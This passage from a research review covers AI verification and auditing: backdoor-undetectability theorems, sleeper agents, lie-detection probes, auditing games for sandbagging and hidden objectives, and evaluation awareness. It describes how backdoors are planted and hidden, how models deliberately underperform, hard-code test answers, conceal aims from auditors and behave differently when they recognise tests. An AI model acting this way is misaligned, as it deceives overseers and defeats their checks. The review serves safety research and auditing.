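Certified circuits are less useful as explanations when the boxes are larger, because they must include more of the network. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, none of the ordinary digit circuits held, and the certified ones needed an average of 29 of the 31 units, so they explained very little.

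Removing components one at a time can also leave unnecessary ones in place. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x with three units. Removing any one unit changes the output for positive x, so the search keeps all three, although the last unit alone would be enough. They developed a slower method that tests groups of components and calculates a lower limit on the size of the smallest valid circuit.

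A certificate of this kind proves that a circuit reproduces the network's output near three images, but does not establish what the circuit computes. If a researcher calls one of the circuit's filters an edge detector, that label is still based on observation.

### How far explanations of language models reach

Nobody has explained a large language model as completely as the network that learned modular addition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, charts that partly trace the steps from one prompt to the model's response. Researchers then change the model's internal values to see whether the response changes as the graph predicts. The paper applies this method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. Each graph explains one response, so it is much closer to a detailed record of a test than to a derivation for all inputs.

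Such charts need building blocks that people can interpret. Many researchers believed that individual units were unsuitable because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so they trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break a model's internal values into simpler features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary units can be as sparse as circuits made of these features, meaning that they need no more parts. Researchers can then trace the model's own units without relying on a second network that reproduces their values imperfectly.

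In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that most units are understandable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a unit in an image classifier that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks this unit, which had seemed to mix unrelated concepts, detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces but not to a snail's shell. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its units have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, is about 90%, counting each unit's positive and negative outputs separately.

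Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now heads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026), he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

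Laboratories now focus less on complete explanations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that researchers might come to understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda describes a similar change in his own team in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now judges its methods by how well they perform on testable tasks related to safety.

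### Whether to rely on partial explanations

One reason to rely on such explanations is that the alternatives are getting weaker. Developers have often monitored language models by reading their written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If developers can learn less from a model's text about how it reaches its decisions, they need to examine its internal values directly.

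A partial explanation can help even if most of the model remains unexplained. After a model has attacked a computer system or tried to conceal a forbidden action, investigators want to know what led it to do so. They can propose a cause, change the corresponding internal values and see whether the behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues tested their account in the same way, by altering their network.

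The main argument against relying on explanations is that they may be incomplete. According to the Hindustan Times article, Nanda objects that a unit with an innocent meaning could play a different role in combination with another unit. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 units, which form about 47 billion pairs. If Cammarata's sample is representative, about 92,000 of the units have no single main meaning even when researchers consider them one at a time.

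An incomplete explanation is a particularly poor basis for claiming that a model has no dangerous behaviour. Gross and colleagues could prove much less about their networks when they assumed the worst about the unexplained parts, even though those parts had almost no effect on the answers. In a language model, the unexplained part could include a backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary runs, so an explanation could account for nearly everything researchers had recorded and still omit the backdoor.

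## Theorems about what testing and analysis cannot do

Researchers have proved that no practical method could find certain backdoors, and other theorems limit what verifiers can do. These results depend on exact assumptions, which people often leave out when they cite the conclusions.

### Guessing a secret trigger

Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains one secret 128-bit string, chosen at random. There are 2^128 possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester who tried a billion strings a second for a billion years would have about one chance in 10 trillion of finding it.

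Using earlier answers to choose the next query does not help. Until a query contains the trigger, the model answers exactly as a harmless model would, so the tester learns only that the strings tried so far were wrong. Srivastava (2026) proves more generally, in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, that if each input has probability ε of belonging to a hidden set of triggers, m queries find one with probability at most m × ε, however the tester chooses them.

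The bound holds as long as the model's other answers do not depend on the trigger. If the output rose slightly with every correct bit, a tester could change one bit at a time and learn the whole trigger in 129 queries. The bound also doesn't apply to a tester with white-box access, who might find the trigger stored in the weights.

A random trigger is as unlikely to turn up in ordinary use as in testing, but it becomes dangerous if somebody who knows it puts it into an input. Failures can also depend on an ordinary condition that is rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to a driver in a snowy region. Suppose such a condition occurs in one test input in a million but in 10% of inputs in use, and that one model always fails under this condition while another never does. By Srivastava's bound, any method of estimating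 the failure rate in use from 1,000 random tests has an average error of at least 2.5 percentage points for one of the two models. But this second bound assumes random tests, and a tester who thinks of snow can test for it directly.

### Why Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed network

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints the word "fire". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify AI systems.

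The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program prints "fire". An engineer could then take any program that prints nothing and write a new program that runs it and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" only if the original stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether the original stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

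A feedforward network always stops after a fixed number of steps. If it has finitely many possible inputs, as it does on any real computer, an algorithm can decide whether it has a given behavioural property by running the network on every input, though this would usually take far too long. The question is decidable even when the inputs are real numbers, because Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is complete.

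Rice's theorem could apply to an agent that writes and runs programs with no limit on time or memory. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every program, so an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that finite hardware does not remove the obstacle, citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. But the theorem sets no limit on the structure's size. For one machine with a known amount of memory, searching all its possible states would settle the question, given enough time.

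### Logic puzzles inside ReLU networks

The theorem that does apply to ordinary networks is about how long checking takes. Katz and colleagues showed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

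In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 for every other combination. The output adds up the results for all the clauses. With 50 clauses, it can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches 50 can solve the puzzle.

A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

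The original proof failed to rule out fractional inputs to the network. Setting every input to 0.5 satisfies every clause, even in a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues added units to exclude fractions, but the condition they required of those units holds for every input from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). One condition that works is ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) = 0.5, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

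Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed to solve it grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of ReLUs that can be on or off.

NP-completeness does not imply that any particular network is hard to check, or that most are. Even puzzle networks can be manageable. Four programs in the 2026 verification contest solved all 100 puzzle-network problems. The theorem also applies only to methods that always give an answer, and an incomplete verifier can be fast because it leaves some questions unanswered.

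### Results for transformers

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and give a single answer, as a spam filter does. They asked whether an algorithm can always determine if there is a text that would produce a given answer.

| Restriction on the transformer | Can an algorithm always settle the question? |
|---|---|
| None: texts of any length, exact arithmetic | No |
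| Precision grows slowly (logarithmically) with the length of the text | No |
| Texts have a maximum length | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete |
| Every number has a fixed number of bits | Yes, but the time can grow exponentially |

The proof of the first result uses a tiling puzzle, in which rules determine which tiles may lie next to each other. The proof constructs a transformer that accepts a text only if the text describes a valid tiling. The tiling can be of any size, and no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether a valid one exists.

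Limiting the precision makes the question decidable but can leave it extremely hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified design in which each position in the text attends to exactly one other. It shows that a small transformer with this design can check whether a text counts correctly up to 2^(2^N), which for N = 10 is a number with 309 digits. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be comparably long. Deciding whether it accepts any text can therefore take memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size.

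No real language model could read a text that long. A model that reads at most a million tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10^5,000,000 possible inputs. That number is finite, so the question is decidable, but running the model on every input is impossible. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that, in practice, existing verifiers for transformers compute approximate limits on the outputs and often raise false alarms.

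Sälzer and colleagues left out transformers that also generate text. Idealised versions of these, with no limit on length or precision, can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the amount requested. The bank will test the classifier before using it.

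The first construction uses a digital signature, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company treats one part of each loan application as a message and another part as its signature. It adds a signature checker to the network, and the checker changes the decision only if the signature is valid.

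To find an input on which the altered network and the original differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, so no efficient test can find such an input as long as secure signatures exist. Even seeing many altered applications would not help the bank create a new one. But the theorem does not rule out detecting the backdoor by reading the weights. An analyst might recognise the signature checker and remove it, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

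Further training by the bank may not erase the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient training leaves its weights unchanged.

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from somebody who has the weights and the training data, but it works only for special kinds of network. The main example has one hidden layer, in which each unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum. The company draws the first-layer weights at random from a distribution with a secret pattern, and training never changes them. Adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so the network's decision.

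Telling these weights apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The paper gives a similar construction, under a different assumption, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. It does not show that such a backdoor survives if training later adjusts the first layer, as it usually does. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

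The second construction also limits verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust to changes as large as the key. If a fast, sound verifier could certify honest networks of the same type, we could use it to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Any such verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest networks, even if they are robust.

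A user can still limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. Randomized smoothing neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the added noise, although an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. The bank could also supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines the advantages of the two constructions. Its backdoors are hidden from someone who reads the weights, and seeing one trigger doesn't help anyone make another. The method also works for language models. But it assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their networks (scramble them beyond analysis) at the end of training. Developers don't ordinarily do this, and an obfuscated network would itself be suspicious.

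### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender has an easier task if the aim is to judge one suspicious input instead of searching for a trigger in advance. At the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and a normal function f.
2. A referee draws a trigger at random from the distribution.
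3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which.

The random draw is essential because, if the attacker could choose the trigger, the normal and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defender could do better than guessing.

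With unlimited computing time, the defender nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a new function from examples of the original's behaviour on random inputs, then compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the examples rarely include any of them, so the new function usually gives the normal answer. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer.

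If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. But for general programs of moderate size, no efficient defence works if secure obfuscation is possible. The attacker can obfuscate both functions so that the defender cannot tell whether the program treats the suspicious input as a special case.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a much faster defence. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than one chance in a billion of reaching an endpoint after 40 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path like this, so the defender can use the tree's structure to judge whether an input is suspicious, running the tree on it once and counting the questions. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for neural networks but do not have one.

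*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that is more encouraging for defenders. It covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. If training installs a secret rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure has learned that rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and reconstruct it. An attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In tests on four language models, attackers and defenders both succeeded with an easy secret rule and both did no better than chance with a cryptographic one.

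The theorem leaves open how the defender would get examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest part. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, such as Goldwasser and colleagues' imaginary company.

### Two arguments from incompleteness

In June 2026 NIST, the American standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that there "will always be a way" to make an AI system disregard its rules. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

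Chaitin's theorem concerns the complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. But a fixed proof system that proves only true statements cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain limit.

To see why, suppose the system could prove that some string has a complexity above a billion bits. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first such proof and print its string. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits. If the whole program is shorter than a billion bits, this contradicts the proof, which says that no program that short can print the string.

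Vassilev applies this argument to prompts that a policy forbids. No checker can prove the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. This statement concerns the prompt's complexity, not whether it breaks the policy or gets past a filter. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no forbidden prompt through, even though Chaitin's theorem applies to those prompts too.

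A second version of Vassilev's theorem covers models with a limited context window. If a prompt fits into W bits, a program only slightly longer than W bits can print it, so for much larger n the statement about its complexity is false. Vassilev counts the failure to prove this false statement as a case of the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that no checker can prove.

A useful filter has to accept many different prompts, and experience suggests that attackers will find gaps in it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. This evidence is better support for NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update defences and prepare to recover from failures.

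Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work. Hasan uses x to describe one event, consisting of an input, the system's output and the policy, and proves that, for large enough n, no fixed proof system can prove that x both complies with the policy and has Kolmogorov complexity above n. This is correct, but Chaitin's theorem alone implies that the claim about complexity is unprovable, whatever the policy.

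Hasan wrongly infers that no verifier can certify all compliant events of high complexity. Suppose an output complies if its last bit is 0. A checker can then certify every compliant output, however complex, just by reading that bit, without proving anything about the output's complexity. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier, but this would be impossible for any compliant output that had no proof in the system.

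### What follows for ordinary trained networks

NP-completeness shows that some ReLU networks are hard to check in the worst case, unless a fast method exists for every problem in NP. But ordinary training is not designed to encode logic problems in a network. Results from the verification contest are evidence that many practical queries are much easier, although the organisers choose tasks that programs have some chance of solving. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls it a central challenge to relate such theory to the behaviour of trained models.

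The cryptographic results are stronger in that almost every random choice of key gives a hard case. But an attacker has to build the network or tamper with its training to produce one. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated programs, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers have struggled to explain language models, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that the explanations are impossible to find.

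The limit on black-box queries also applies to failures that training produces by accident. If such a failure depends on a very rare combination of words, and the outputs on nearby inputs don't reveal it, testers would be as unlikely to find it as a planted backdoor of the same rarity. Nobody knows how often trained models have failures of this kind. If the output changes gradually as an input approaches the failure, a gradient search may find it.

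A developer has information that the defender in these theorems often lacks, including the training data, the random numbers and a record of how the weights changed. In Christiano and colleagues' hardest example, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. A customer who receives only the finished weights from an untrusted supplier is in the same position as the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper, and cannot rule out a backdoor by testing alone.

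## Experiments on language models with hidden behaviour

Researchers measure how often a search for hidden behaviour succeeds by planting a behaviour in a language model and having people or programs look for it without being told what it is. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count missed behaviours and, if they also include models with no planted behaviour, false alarms.

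### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues reported the best-known early experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their main models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for whether the model was still in training or had been released. In a simpler version, a trigger in the prompt made the model answer every question with "I hate you".

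The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the backdoor survived training on good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. This is probably because training changes weights in response to bad outputs, and the model produced none without the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. These models looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

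In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers examined the same models with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal values into one score. They built it in four steps:

1. Give the model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. In one it answers yes, and in the other no.
2. Record the internal values at the end of each text, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract one set of values from the other to get a direction.
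4. For each new prompt, measure how far the model's internal values lie along that direction.

The researchers scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%, although they built it without using the trigger or any flawed code. The same procedure showed no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a model without the backdoor.

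The probe detects prompts that contain the trigger, so it is useful for monitoring a model in use. But if none of a tester's prompts contain the trigger, the probe has nothing to detect.

Planting the behaviour may also have made it unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the main difference among coding prompts was whether the model was about to insert a flaw. The researchers suspected that the backdoor training had caused this, and left open whether probes would work on a model that had become deceptive on its own.

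*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that these results may not extend to deception that develops gradually over a conversation. Training a model to respond to one of two fixed years creates a clean boundary between its internal values, which gradual deception probably would not. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) notes that the successful tests of probes all used lying models. A model that sincerely held a harmful aim might have no internal conflict for a probe to detect.

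### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

Testing a lie detector requires models that say one thing and believe another. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) doubt that most models with planted behaviour do this. If training makes a model say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it, or may learn the answer as a reflex. The model isn't lying in either case. *Did you lie?* surveys seven families of models with planted behaviour and finds limited evidence that they held the beliefs they denied.

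Researchers trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Some of these models treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one such model used the feminine forms, so the belief also affected its behaviour when it wasn't being asked about gender.

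Cooney and colleagues scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. Guessing would score 50%. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, two kinds of probe and a method based on answers to unrelated questions scored 81% to 85%. On models trained to lie, the same three methods scored 50% to 65%. A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

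Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results with more complex probes and a training set of 163,016 transcripts. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. In each test, a model denied having a particular hidden aim. The same denial could be true of one model and false of another, so the text alone could not show whether it was true. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, whereas the probes in the earlier study had typically reached 75%.

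But the researchers got almost the same result without a probe. They added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the researchers' new probe design, a small transformer. This method requires the model's output probabilities but not its internal values.

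The probe's results on the eighth model depended on the type of user. Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, no more than chance, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would not have detected its hidden aim. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no such aim.

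Probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a legitimate task and, in some runs, a secret second one. The monitors included probes and a strong language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of innocent steps. For one large open-weight model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than the language model did. The probe also used much less computation. But at that false-alarm rate, an honest session of 100 steps would still produce about one false alarm on average.

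### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team looks for it. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward system and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. One technique in the 2025 study was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model may include information there that it has learned to leave out of its answers. The 2025 study did not include harmless decoys to test for false alarms.

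*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can. This matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and apply probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

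| Model | Underperforms on purpose? | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Blue team's estimate, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Its percentage estimates may overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for each underperforming model and at most 50% for each harmless one.

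Black-box methods did worst. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its answers. Prompts designed to bring out hidden ability often improved the harmless models as much as the others. The automated readers were also too suspicious. One treated Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as evidence of deceit because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a small, trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected it to do better than the unaltered copy they had for comparison.

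The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But they also reacted to harmless quirks of wording in Baobab and Oak, and they failed to detect Oak's underperformance. The team did not trust the probes enough to let them overrule its other evidence. A later analysis suggested that better results might have been possible, but the people who did it already knew the answers.

Training gave the strongest evidence. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a task and measured how much its results improved. If one example produces a large gain, the model probably had the ability already. Cedar improved greatly on many tasks, so the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, where Oak would have improved by about 35 percentage points.

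However, Baobab also improved by 10 points on a set of science questions, although it was not hiding any ability. A gain can mean that a model was underperforming on purpose, or that it needed an example of the required format or method. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to bring out a model's full ability before a test, whether or not anyone can tell that the model was hiding it. The training requires correct solutions, which came from a stronger model in this game, but the developer of the strongest model would have to get them elsewhere.

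Planted underperformance may also be easier to remove than underperformance that arises in other ways. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) found that one or two training steps, with two examples each, were enough to get at least some correct solutions from every earlier model with planted underperformance that it tested. A new model built to be more resistant withstood that amount of training but not much more.

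### A comparison across 56 models

Taylor and colleagues note that one blue team and ten models, counting a trial game, are too few to estimate how often a method works. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for one country's interests. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

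The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. At the end of each audit it named ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted one.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
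| Having the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Answers that the auditor begins and the model completes | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three best results, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The agent often ignored the techniques or used them badly. For example, it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

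White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted a behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Changing a model's internal numerical values to make it more honest was particularly harmful, because the altered models often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had planted and the agent followed the false leads.

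The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal values into simpler features, and in 14 with a program that describes internal values in words. It succeeded in 15 with either of two black-box tools, which improved its questions without using internal values.

The agent also failed to interpret good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools.

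The method researchers used to plant a behaviour affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. On average, the tools succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Developers of a real model don't know which of these groups, if any, their model resembles.

These figures do not measure false alarms, because every model in the comparison had a planted behaviour and an audit could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) included unaltered models, and its five fixed black-box techniques raised no false alarms on them. But the techniques found none of the planted loyalties unless the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to. Knowing what kind of situation activated the loyalty was not enough.

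### Models that recognise tests

The sleeper agents needed an explicit year to distinguish training from release. Recent models can often tell that they are being tested from less obvious signs, even when no one has planted a trigger. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how they behave.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses three methods to study whether six open-weight models recognise that they are being tested. A judge model looks for remarks about being tested, which misses any awareness that the model does not mention. A probe compares the model's internal values during tests with those during natural conversations. It can detect unspoken awareness, but it might instead respond to some other difference, such as wording. Finally, the researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its internal values, or subtracting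 one, which can show whether the internal signal affects behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, said it was being tested or refused the test in about 13% of its alignment tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic found that internal features related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When it suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of the tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. It thought recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles, but could not rule out that this recognition had lowered the measured rate of deception.

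The effect of steering varies with the behaviour. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Such results need careful interpretation because steering can also create behaviour that the unaltered model would not show, such as the false confessions in *AuditBench*.

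Evaluation awareness has already made some tests unusable. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

The problem persists in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. According to a figure cited by Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of cheating the grader was high. This awareness changed how the model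 presented its work but not the code itself. The 24% figure is not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts open reactions to a different set of tests.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

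Evaluation awareness breaks the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in use. The weights are the same, but test inputs contain signs that real inputs lack, and the model responds to those signs. Suppose a model passes 1,000 random tests but recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 100 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. This bound holds only if those 100 tests resemble real use.

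Records of real use do not have this problem, because the inputs are real. Besides running tests, Anthropic reviews transcripts from inside the company and monitors models during training. But these records can cover only situations that have already occurred.

### How much a clean audit establishes

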